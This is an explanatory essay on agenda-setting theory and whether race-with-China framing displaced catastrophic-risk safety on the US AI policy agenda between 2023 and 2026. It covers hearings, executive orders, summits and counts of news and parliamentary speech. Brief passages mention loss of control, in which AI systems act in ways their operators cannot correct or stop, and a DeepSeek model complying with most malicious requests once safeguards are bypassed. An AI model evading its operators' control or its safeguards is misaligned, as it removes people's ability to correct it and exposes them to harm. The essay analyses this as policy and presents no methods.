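# When competitiveness framing displaces safety on the AI policy agenda

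## What does it mean for one concern to displace another on the policy agenda?

The policy agenda is the set of problems that government officials are giving serious attention at a given time. Artificial intelligence (AI) has been on the United States government's agenda since at least 2016, when federal bodies were publishing strategy documents about it. Some officials treat AI as a possible cause of catastrophe that government should prevent, while others treat it as a contest, usually with China, that the country could lose. Many do both, sometimes in the same speech.

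Agenda setting is the process by which some problems get officials' attention and others don't. Political scientists have studied it for more than fifty years, mostly in areas such as pollution, crime, nuclear power and oil spills. Their theories apply reasonably well to AI, and they help make more precise the often loose claim that talk of a race with China pushed safety aside.

### Attention, preference and law

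Signé (2026) observes in *From agenda setting to policy adoption* that only some problems reach government agendas, because attention and resources are limited, and that some of those problems never lead to a policy. The usual explanation for the shortage comes from the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that people make decisions with limited mental capacity and can consciously attend to only one thing at a time.

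Governments get round this by dividing the work. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, describe how policy subsystems handle thousands of issues at any moment. A subsystem consists of the committees, agencies, interest groups and experts that normally deal with one policy area. Subsystems work in parallel and mostly out of public view, while Congress and the president take up high-profile issues one or a few at a time. A formula for farm subsidies therefore hardly competes with AI while specialists are handling both, but problems do compete when they need the president's time. Large policy changes also tend to happen at the top of government.

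Baumgartner and colleagues attribute abrupt policy reversals mostly to shifts in attention, while preferences stay fairly stable. Their example is a policy that helps economic growth but harms human rights. A decision-maker who cares about both may support the policy while she is focused on growth, then oppose it after a scandal draws her attention to human rights. A senator who wants both a lead over China and safeguards against catastrophe could likewise reverse her position on AI without any change in her preferences. In opinion polls, asking whether people favour a rule measures their preference but not the issue's salience, which is how much it matters to them relative to other issues.

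Law and the agenda can also change separately. A place on the agenda is a precondition for major change, but opponents often weaken a reform when it comes to a decision. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, give the example of school shootings, which attract great attention but seldom lead to new policy. They also warn that a new statute can be a poor sign of change, since many statutes only send more money to existing programmes. Subsystems, meanwhile, keep making small changes to rules when few outsiders are watching. A year full of hearings may therefore produce no law, so the lack of a law is weak evidence that officials were ignoring the problem.

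### The competition frame and the safety frame

Druckman (2001), in *Implications of Framing Effects*, complained that scholars in many fields use "frame" without a precise and consistent definition. The useful sense for AI policy is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations weigh more than others. Researchers call this emphasis framing. In equivalency framing, by contrast, a speaker puts the same fact in different words, such as "nine in ten patients survive the operation" and "one in ten dies." Emphasis framing changes the content itself. A witness who talks to a committee about Chinese chip production and a witness who talks about engineered viruses may both be giving it accurate but different facts about the same technology.

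A speaker who uses the competition frame presents AI as a contest for economic or strategic lead, usually between the United States and China. The economic contest is for markets, investment and jobs, and the strategic one is for military and intelligence power. Speakers routinely combine the two, but they can support opposite policies. A ban on selling advanced chips to China reduces American firms' sales, so someone who cares mainly about the commercial contest may oppose it while someone who cares mainly about the military one demands it.

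Competitiveness framing has to involve a rival. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, treated "AI Competition" and "Economic Gold Rush" as separate stories when it compared four that the press tells about AI. The other two were "Killer Robots" and "World Without Work". A speech about how much richer AI will make everyone fits the gold-rush story, but it becomes a competition speech if the speaker adds that another country will get there first.

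The safety frame presents AI as a possible cause of catastrophic harm that policy should prevent. The harm might come from misuse, such as someone using a model to help make a biological weapon, or from loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its operators cannot correct or stop. Biased hiring software, lost jobs and invasions of privacy also matter, but they fall outside this frame. They have their own advocates and remedies, and often their own committees, and a legislature could hold many hearings on them without anyone raising the possibility of catastrophe.

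Mixing the two up would spoil any measurement, as earlier research shows. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) analysed 63 strategic AI documents that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020. It found a striking amount of language about ethical concerns such as privacy, transparency, fairness and inequality. But the events and statistics that the documents cited were overwhelmingly economic or geopolitical, and broad ethical statements often led to no specific proposal. These findings are good evidence that economic and geopolitical thinking about AI was well established in Washington before 2023, but they provide little evidence of how much attention catastrophic risk was getting.

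Schiff also found that some ethical concerns survived in the documents in what he calls a "hybrid" form, as a means to the older economic goal. Officials wanted trustworthy AI because consumers who trusted it would use more of it. A simple count of how often each concern appears would miss this. Something similar could happen to safety. An official might keep mentioning catastrophic risk every week and argue each time that the remedy is for America to stay ahead.

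### How concerns rise and fall

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives the best-known account of how a problem reaches the point of decision. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as a theory for conditions of ambiguity, where people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Kingdon divided policymaking into three largely independent streams.

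In the problem stream, people come to see conditions they had put up with as problems that call for action. Statistics, feedback from existing programmes or a dramatic event can cause this change. In the policy stream, specialists work out solutions, often long before anyone in power wants one. Ideas survive if they look technically feasible, affordable and compatible with the values of the people who would have to adopt them. The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from interest groups and who holds office.

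A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, an available solution and favourable politics coincide. Kingdon gave a large role to policy entrepreneurs, the advocates who wait for a window and then attach their solution to the current problem. They need to have the solution ready because, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) put it, attention often "lurches to another problem" before anyone can work out options from scratch, and most windows close unused. On this view, safety advocates could lose their chance of legislation without losing any argument, because another issue came up while the bill was still in draft.

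Kingdon called the dramatic events in the problem stream focusing events, and used the term broadly to cover crises, powerful symbols and even a policymaker's personal experience. The political scientist Thomas Birkland thought this too broad, an argument he restates in Birkland (2018). Under his 1997 definition, which DeLeo and colleagues quote, a focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and that harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community of interest. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

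Birkland spoke of *potential* focusing events because nobody can predict how much attention an event will draw. DeLeo and colleagues, Birkland among them, concluded that COVID-19 did not meet the definition of a focusing event because experts had expected something like it, it unfolded over months, and it was not confined to one area. It still dominated the agenda of Congress, while many events that do meet the definition have little effect. Research on disasters suggests that policy windows tend to open after experience with a problem has accumulated, and seldom after a single event. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, however, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

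The condition about revealing possible harm matters a good deal for AI because a near miss can count, while a steady improvement in a model's score on a test of hacking skill would not. In Kingdon's terms, that improvement is an indicator, and indicators usually draw attention more slowly.

Kingdon's theory is about the moment of opportunity. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium tries to explain why policy in one area can stay almost unchanged for decades and then change all at once. Their *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* describes American policymaking as remarkable for both stability and dramatic change.

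The stable periods depend on what they call a policy monopoly, a subsystem that a single interest dominates with the support of a simple and attractive policy image. A policy image mixes facts with emotional appeal. Their standard case is civilian nuclear power. While people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise, a small community of specialists made the policy. The monopoly began to collapse when opponents raised images of danger and environmental damage. New participants then felt entitled to a say, and they took the issue to new venues, which are institutions with authority to decide it, such as a committee, an agency, a state legislature or a court. A campaign that fails in one venue can succeed in another.

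Baumgartner and colleagues use American crime policy to illustrate the abrupt phase. Press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it all rose together in the late 1960s. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three measures then stopped moving together, and crime policy returned to its subsystem.

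The same pattern appears in budgets. If governments adjusted smoothly to circumstances, yearly changes in spending should roughly form a bell curve. Baumgartner and colleagues examined 60 categories of federal spending from 1947 to 2003 and found a very large number of tiny changes, too few moderate ones and too many huge ones.

One frame can also displace another without any new problem appearing. If the prevailing image of AI changes from a dangerous technology to a national asset under threat, different committees and agencies will see it as their responsibility and ask different questions about it, even if the underlying facts have changed very little.

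Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, offers a gloomier theory, in which attention fades largely of its own accord. His "issue-attention cycle" has five stages:

1. *Pre-problem.* A bad condition exists and some experts are already alarmed, but the public has barely noticed.
2. *Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.* Often after some dramatic series of events, the public becomes alarmed, and also confident that society can solve the problem fairly soon.
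3. *Realising the cost.* People find out that a solution would be expensive and would take away things that many of them enjoy. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, but they also let people get about.
4. *Gradual decline of interest.* Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid the thought, and others are bored. By now another issue is usually entering its own second stage, and novelty gives it the stronger claim on attention.
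5. *Post-problem.* The issue goes into a long limbo, with occasional revivals.

Programmes and agencies that governments set up during the period of alarm tend to survive into the limbo, and Downs thought that a problem at this stage almost always got more attention on average than one in the first stage, which the public had yet to discover. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, found that organisational activity in government peaks during or just after the height of public concern.

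According to Downs, the problems likely to go through the cycle are those that hurt only a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. Catastrophic risk from AI fits the first two conditions fairly well, since most people are not suffering from it in daily life and many of them find the same technology useful. Whether it remains exciting presumably depends on future events.

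In Downs's fourth stage, interest in the old issue is already declining, because of cost and boredom, when a new issue draws attention. So a rise in attention to one issue as another fades doesn't by itself show that the new issue caused the decline. Sometimes it does cause it. DeLeo and colleagues note that on bitterly contested issues, advocates may flood a debate with their own version of the problem to deny agenda space to everyone else.

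### How to measure displacement

Displacement occurs when attention to one concern falls because attention to a rival has grown. Establishing it requires evidence of both the fall and its cause, and even the fall must be measured carefully. The figures below are invented for a hypothetical legislature that holds hearings on AI over three years.

| Year | AI hearings | Hearings on safety | Safety's share | Reading |
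|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 30 | 30% | Starting point |
| Two | 200 | 40 | 20% | Dilution |
| Three | 200 | 20 | 10% | Candidate for displacement |

In year two, safety's share of AI hearings falls by a third through dilution. The legislature holds ten more hearings on safety than the year before, but hearings on other aspects of AI grow faster. Dilution may still matter, since a legislator who hears about catastrophe in one hearing out of five may think it a smaller part of the subject than one who hears about it in nearly one out of three. Only in year three do officials give safety less time than they did before.

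The choice of measure matters in CSET's press study, which covered more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020. The Competition frame was the most common of the four studied, both in raw numbers and as a share of articles that mention AI, and by 2020 it appeared about as often as the other three combined. The Killer Robots frame had nearly matched it by share in 2015 but was the least common of the four by 2020. This does not show that Competition displaced Killer Robots. If the total number of articles about AI grew enough, the share of killer-robot stories could have fallen while their number held steady or even rose. More than 95 per cent of the articles also used none of the four frames, so Competition could have grown without taking space from the others.

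Hearings are scarcer than newspaper articles, so the competition for them is more real. But if a researcher files each hearing under only one heading and the total stays at 200, any fall under "safety" must appear as a rise under another heading. A hearing on how to stop China from stealing a dangerous model belongs under both "safety" and "competitiveness", and if the researcher records both, the two frames can rise together. Recording what the speakers want done about the danger also helps to catch the kind of absorption that Schiff found.

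A fall in safety hearings does not show what caused it. In the invented example, assuming for simplicity that each hearing has one heading, 90 of the 200 hearings in year two were on competition and 70 were on topics other than competition or safety. If competition rose to 110 in year three while those other topics stayed at 70, competition may have displaced safety. If competition stayed at 90 and hearings on copyright and children's use of chatbots made up the difference, safety fell by the same amount, but the competition frame did not cause the fall.

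A matching rise is still weak evidence of displacement. Baumgartner and colleagues had long records of press coverage, public concern and hearings on crime, and they could not say which of the three was the primary cause, because each increased the others. A fall in safety hearings also has several other possible explanations, which need to be ruled out. The public may have tired of the subject, as Downs would expect, or nothing alarming may have happened that year. The legislature may have passed a law and moved on. An election may have replaced the committee chairs who cared about safety. The work may also have moved to an agency or a state legislature, where a count of national hearings would miss it, so it is better to count in more than one place.

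The order of events is the easiest check for displacement. If safety hearings began to fall in January and talk of a race picked up only in June, that talk did not start the decline. The evidence for displacement is much stronger if the same committee chairs who stopped holding safety hearings gave the time to competition than if the two changes happened in different committees. Their stated reasons help too, especially when they are specific, such as when a chair drops a planned hearing and says that new rules would hand the lead to China, or a sponsor removes a testing requirement from a bill after colleagues raise the same objection. Politicians do not always give their real reasons, so a comparison also helps, ideally with a legislature whose members followed the same news about AI but heard much less about the race. If safety hearings fell just as far there, boredom or a quiet year is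 the more likely explanation.

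## Did competition displace safety between 2023 and early 2026?

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government. In July 2025 his successor, Donald Trump, published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. Few people on either side of the debate deny that Washington's priorities had changed. It is harder to say how far attention to catastrophic risk fell and whether framing AI as a competition caused the fall, partly because almost nobody has collected the relevant data.

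### The starting point

Talk of an AI race was common well before 2023. For *Contending Frames*, their CSET study of press coverage, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They used a separate list of search terms for each of four frames. An article counted as using the competition frame if a term such as "arms race", "Sputnik" or "rivalry" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI.

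| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Killer Robots lost share after 2015, but it still appeared 96 times in 2020, twice its yearly average for the previous eight years. Its share seems to have fallen because total AI coverage grew. The 2020 figures imply roughly 56,000 AI articles in that year alone, well over two fifths of the whole collection. There is no sign that the race story displaced the killer-robot story.

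The competition frame followed a similar pattern in an earlier CSET study of about 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. The number of articles using the frame grew from 2012 to 2019, but its share of AI coverage peaked in 2015.

The Killer Robots and Competition categories don't match the safety and competition frames very well. The search terms for Killer Robots included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity", but also "autonomous weapons" and "laws of war", so we can't tell from the totals how many of the 480 uses concerned catastrophe. Competition counts a firm announcing its part in a "battle for talent" as well as a senator worrying about China, and three press-release services (PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire) supplied 509 of its 1,702 uses. The New York Times used Killer Robots more often than Competition, 121 times to 105.

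Government documents are closer to the policy agenda than newspapers are. Schiff coded 63 federal documents, about 2,300 pages in total, paragraph by paragraph. He worked alone, so no second coder checked his judgements. Innovation appeared as a frame in 59 of the documents, ethics in 57 and geopolitics in 37. Innovation was the most-used frame in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in only 4. Rivalry between states was a common theme but seldom the main one, and much of the innovation material is closer to the gold-rush story than to a contest with China. Schiff noted that the famous warnings of catastrophe from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared.

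Ulnicane (2022), in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?*, read 49 policy documents from the European Union and the United States, published between 2016 and 2018 by governments, international organisations, consultancies and think tanks. She compared two frames qualitatively, without counts, one about economic growth and competitiveness and the other about using technology for social problems such as disease and climate change. She set out to study a controversy between the frames but didn't find one, because the documents mention both goals with no discussion of whether they conflict. They do tend to present regulation as a danger to competitiveness. The main exception was the European Commission, which regarded strong rules as an advantage that Europe could offer in global competition.

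This research did not measure the safety frame directly, but it suggests that catastrophic risk had almost no regular place in official AI policy before 2023, whereas economic advantage was firmly established. Some of the change after 2023 may therefore have been a return to earlier priorities.

### The rise of catastrophic risk in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of the largest language models. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by leading AI scientists and company executives. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) recounts that the signatories asked governments to rank the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear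 war.

On 16 May 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee opened a series of hearings called "Oversight of A.I." with a session on rules for the technology. Senators and witnesses discussed licences for AI developers, compulsory audits, a new federal regulator and an international one. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged the senators to regulate his industry.

Biden's Executive Order 14110 followed on 30 October and, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), imposed safety-testing requirements on prominent AI developers. Two days later the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both signed the summit's declaration, and *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) cites this as evidence that rivals can cooperate on AI safety.

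The surge also appears in news coverage. *Framing Generative AI Governance in Online News* (Couaran, Pathania and Nair, 2026) collected 1.1 million online articles from November 2022 to June 2026 that mentioned generative AI and some sign of policy or regulation. It scored them for six frames, first using keywords in nine languages and then using a language model to check whether each article's meaning fitted the frame. The "risk and safety" frame covers many kinds of harm and threat, including existential ones. Its monthly score roughly quadrupled between September and October 2023.

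Even so, the competition frame had persisted. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of the "Oversight of A.I." hearings from 2023 and 2024, identifies "AI nationalism" as a recurring theme. One witness, the AI executive Rijul Gupta, agreed that "something needs to be done" but warned senators against copying China's state-driven regulation. He used China as an example of how not to regulate, whereas it is usually presented as a rival about to overtake America.

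In July 2023, two months after Altman's appearance, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing, *Commanding Heights* (2023), on how to keep America ahead in critical and emerging technologies. Congress would have seemed preoccupied with AI's dangers to someone who followed only the Senate Judiciary Committee that year, and with China to someone who followed only the select committee.

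Experts outside government did much to start the debate over risk, and not only in America. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) hand-coded 74 opinion pieces about AI published in leading Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians 14. The pieces put more emphasis on *short-term* risks from 2022 onwards, and "risk" in 2023 often meant misinformation or lost jobs. The sample is small and comes from one country, but it fits the impression that many politicians were responding to an alarm that other people had raised.

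### The reversal in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. On 23 January he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, whose stated policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". *Bounding the Black Box* describes the change as an explicit move to prioritise economic competitiveness and innovation over strict risk mitigation.

The next international summit met in Paris on 10 and 11 February, and its organisers had replaced "Safety" in its name with "Action". Vice President JD Vance told delegates that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Sixty countries endorsed the closing declaration, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, but the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

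European leaders had also shifted toward competitiveness. Mark Scott's analysis for the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), reports that French President Emmanuel Macron promised a simpler approach to regulation and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced €50 billion of public money for AI infrastructure. Scott concluded that competition had become the "North Star" for lawmakers worldwide. He also wrote that AI policymaking had until recently focused almost exclusively on safety, but this is too strong. The documents that Ulnicane and Schiff studied emphasized growth and competitiveness, and Congress was holding hearings on technological leadership in mid-2023.

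Trump's AI Action Plan appeared on 23 July 2025, together with three executive orders on data centres, exports and government procurement. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, later cited the plan when he called for investment in interpretability (research into what happens inside an AI model) and in systems for keeping AI under control. Although the plan was about winning a race, it evidently still included work on loss of control, much as earlier federal strategies included ethics.

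The fullest account of the change in Congress is *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) by Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets and light regulation. Thierer calls the earlier debate "far more fear-based" and plainly welcomes the change. He also took part in the debate, testifying at three House hearings between April and June 2025. At one of them, he urged Congress to impose a moratorium on what he considered excessive AI regulation, chiefly by the states.

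His main evidence is a comparison of two Senate hearings, the Judiciary session of May 2023 and a Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025 titled "Winning the AI Race". At the 2025 hearing, the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, said he wanted to remove restraints on the AI supply chain, and many senators called beating China a top priority. Altman testified again, and this time he said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous".

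Thierer's opponents describe the same change. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the race argument, collects similar statements from the 2025 hearings, including a warning not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The description is probably sound, since a supporter and a critic agree on it. But two hearings are a very small sample, and these were held by different committees, with a change in control of the Senate between them. A committee responsible for industry might well have chosen a title like "Winning the AI Race" even in 2023.

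### What the counts show

Overall attention to AI grew throughout the period. In 75 countries, legislative proceedings mentioned AI 1,557 times in 2023 and 1,889 times in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). Congressional committees heard 5 witnesses on AI in 2017 and 102 in 2025. Industry's share rose from 13 to 37 per cent between those years, making it the largest group, while academia's share fell to 15 per cent. Neither set of figures covers what was said. The shift from academia towards industry may still matter for safety, because academics were prominent among those who warned about AI's risks in 2023, although many academics study other subjects.

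A growing total makes dilution likely, and newspaper coverage illustrates this. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that the share of Wall Street Journal articles on AI-related risk rose from 0.31 per cent in 2016 to 7.70 per cent in 2025, with a sharp increase after 2022. The paper is written for investors and uses a very broad notion of risk, but Journal readers were still encountering more about AI's dangers in 2025 than at any earlier point in the decade.

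Couaran and colleagues' data appear to show the opposite, because they measure emphasis *within* coverage of generative AI and its governance. The figures below are simple averages of their published monthly scores, which have no stated unit and so can only be compared with one another.

| Period | Risk and safety | Economic competition and labour |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2023 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
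| July–December 2023 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| January–June 2024 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| July–December 2024 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| January–June 2025 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| July–December 2025 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| January–June 2026 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

The risk and safety score fell by about two thirds between the first half of 2024 and the second half of 2025. The competition score, in the right-hand column, also fell, by about two fifths. It should have risen if competition had been displacing safety.

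The monthly risk score was very high in October 2023 (1.63) and January 2024 (1.52). It then dropped to an average of 0.66 from February to October 2024, while Biden was still president. In November 2024, the month of Trump's election, it fell from 0.91 to 0.30. The competition score barely changed that month, and it had declined during the earlier drop in risk.

This is evidence against displacement in the news, but it isn't strong. The right-hand category combines national competition with jobs, automation and market dynamics, so a drop in stories about employment could mask a rise in stories about China. The risk category has a similar problem. The analysis also covers only what journalists wrote, which may differ from what officials paid attention to.

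Speeches in parliament are a more direct measure. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) draws on 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the US House of Representatives, between January 2023 and April 2026. A broad keyword search first picked out speeches that might concern AI. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then identified 5,317 that connected AI with work, and coded each for the threats or opportunities it mentioned and the policies it proposed. The model agreed with a human coder on whether a speech was relevant in 97.8 per cent of 538 test cases.

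The study covers work and does not address catastrophe, but it shows where national competitiveness comes up when politicians are discussing something else. Competitiveness and innovation were the largest group of opportunities that speakers mentioned, at 37.8 per cent. Among the threats, 53.1 per cent concerned job losses and insecure incomes, and 14.8 per cent concerned falling behind in the AI economy. The coding allowed a speech to contain both a threat and an opportunity, and some did. A politician can evidently worry about redundancies and foreign competitors in the same speech, and may offer more investment in AI as the answer to both. Support for adoption and investment made up 55.2 per cent of policy responses, compared with 21.8 per cent for regulation and restriction.

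### Competition or a new government?

The obvious rival explanation for what happened in Washington is that voters changed the government. Republicans took control of the Senate from Democrats in early January 2025 and of the presidency on 20 January. They had already promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. They objected that it hindered innovation and also that it imposed left-wing ideas on AI development, an objection that has little to do with China.

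Competition framing was already strong under Biden, whose administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China and in October 2024 issued a national security memorandum on maintaining American leadership in AI. But the administration kept its safety-testing requirements in force throughout, so the framing alone was not enough to remove them. Trump, whose party had several reasons to dislike the executive order that imposed them, ended them almost immediately after taking office.

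Chueri and Törnberg's results suggest that the change of US administration in January 2025 would have altered the language used about AI whatever China was doing. Among speeches that took a clear view of AI's effects on work, roughly 80 to 86 per cent of those by conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties spoke of opportunities, compared with less than a third of those by the radical left. Parties in government were also somewhat more likely to talk about opportunities than parties in opposition, after controlling for ideology, country and year. These are associations, and they cover only speeches about work. But both the Republicans' ideology and their move from opposing the president to supporting one would lead us to expect more enthusiasm about AI from them.

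The Paris summit of February 2025 is the main difficulty for this explanation. Macron was president of France and von der Leyen led the European Commission in both 2023 and 2025, yet both were emphasising competition by the time of the summit. They may have been reacting to the new American government, or to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model had surprised the industry a few weeks before. Either way they were reacting to competitors, so the competitiveness framing seems to have had some influence of its own. The summit doesn't show how much safety work their governments gave up in exchange.

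In the United States, the election is the most plausible explanation for the repeal of Biden's order, and officials used competition to justify it. The competition frame also shaped the policy that followed, since a government that merely disliked regulation could have stopped at repeal. In the executive branch, competition displaced safety in the limited sense that officials removed a safety rule and gave national dominance as their goal. The texts of the orders can't show whether those officials also spent less time on catastrophic risk.

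Another possibility is that AI became too big a subject for any one concern to dominate. Freshfields' *AI on the Hill* (2025), a law firm's briefing, counted six significant congressional hearings on AI in April 2025, covering fields such as energy, education and health. Thierer's own three appearances, which he recounts in a companion piece for the R Street Institute, dealt with DeepSeek, European and state regulation, and the government's use of AI. Only the first was mainly about China. In the 33 parliaments, the share of AI speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0 per cent in 2023 to 33.8 per cent in early 2026.

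If the debate about AI only broadened, safety's share of it would fall, but safety would not necessarily get less attention overall. AI's share of all speeches in those parliaments rose from 1.06 per cent in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in 2026. Excluding AI speeches about work, the share still rose, from about 0.87 to about 1.13 per cent. This left more room for other AI topics, including catastrophe, but how much of it went to catastrophe is unknown.

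Nobody appears to have published a count of congressional hearings, bills or speeches from 2023 to 2026 that sorts them into safety and competition. The existing series cover witnesses, mentions of AI, or work. Ideally, such a count would focus on the House, where Republicans held the majority throughout, so a change in party control could not explain a change in subject.

The House select committee that examined technological leadership in July 2023 returned to AI on 25 June 2025, which allows a rough comparison. Mark Beall, of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, told its members that the country was in two races. Beall (2025) said the first was a familiar contest with China for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage. The second was a race towards artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, which he described as humanity "against time and our own creation".

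Several members discussed the second race. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, quotes the Hawaii Democrat Jill Tokuda asking whether any state, "including our own", might lose control of its systems. The South Dakota Republican Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Others focused on the first race. In Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*, the Iowa Republican Zach Nunn calls AI the new Cold War and the Manhattan Project of his generation.

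The 2025 hearing gave loss of control over AI a prominent place, even though the committee exists to deal with competition from China and was under the same party's control. Two hearings prove little, but Thierer's argument also depends heavily on two, and these two give a different impression.

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests where individual members of Congress stood on competition and safety. It used one AI model to search for every member's public statements and another to score them. Most members with a view on AI mentioned China. About 20 took seriously the possibility of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The search found no substantial quotations about AI for 151 members. The post calls its scores noisy, and because it covers a single moment, it can't show whether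 attention to safety declined.

The post lists 21 members of Congress who took AGI seriously and describes seven of them as worried only or mainly about losing a race. Nancy Mace, a Republican from South Carolina, said that if America fell behind China "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". She accepted much of what safety advocates say about how powerful the technology will become, but drew the opposite conclusion about what to do.

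Safety concerns still came up in meetings on other subjects. In April 2026, Newsday reported on a House subcommittee's AI roundtable where members began with matters such as federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, then one after another voiced fears about where the technology was going.

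## How does the competition argument work against safety rules, and is it sound?

Nancy Mace's remark that falling behind China would make other risks look tame is a short version of an argument that executives, lobbyists and officials have used against AI rules for years. In full it runs:

1. A rival, almost always China, is close behind the United States.
2. Whoever leads in AI gains large advantages that last.
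3. Safety rules slow the leader down.
4. The rival will not accept similar rules.
5. The rules therefore cost the country more than they save.

People can make this argument without denying that AI is dangerous. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an essay against safety regulation in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Safety advocates ask officials to act early against a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, and Andreessen warns officials about a different one.

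The rules might prevent a catastrophe, and the conclusion also depends on how likely that catastrophe is and how bad it would be compared with losing the lead. Speakers usually leave this comparison out.

### The case for taking China seriously

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes the case more fully than most, and it stands to gain if the US government holds back Chinese competitors. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) contrasts a future in which the United States has a commanding lead with one in which Chinese developers are level or nearly level.

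Part of the worry is that powerful AI could make repression easier by doing much of the surveillance and enforcement for which authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people. Another part is military, because Anthropic expects that a government could field a new AI capability within weeks. It gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. The company argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to it.

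The competition argument is most persuasive to people worried about catastrophe when it appeals to safety itself. In a close race, companies would feel more pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Chinese labs also have a weaker safety record. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when a common technique was used to bypass safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Chinese labs often publish their models' weights too, and anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

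This version of the argument is compatible with safety rules. Anthropic thinks that tighter controls on chips could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and a country that far ahead could give up some of its lead to proceed more cautiously. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to do roughly that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slowing improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Others who worry about China were not persuaded, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

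In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes most of Anthropic's case. He isn't convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer. He also objects that the company allows for only two futures, when Chinese AI could keep pace without entrenching repression around the world, much as the internet spread without making every country democratic. He partly accepts Anthropic's argument about Mythos, because a Chinese regulation on software vulnerabilities might require a lab to tell the government what such a model finds. However, it is unclear which companies and researchers the regulation covers.

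### How close is China, and what does it want?

Three sources from 2026 disagree about how far China trails the United States in AI, but none puts it far behind. In May, Anthropic put the American lead in model capability at "at least several months" and admitted that such estimates are uncertain. Modern Diplomacy's *AI Sovereignty and the New Cold War* put DeepSeek's V4 model three to six months behind in April, though it is a weak source for a technical estimate. Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* says Chinese developers are closing the gap, with heavy help from the Communist Party.

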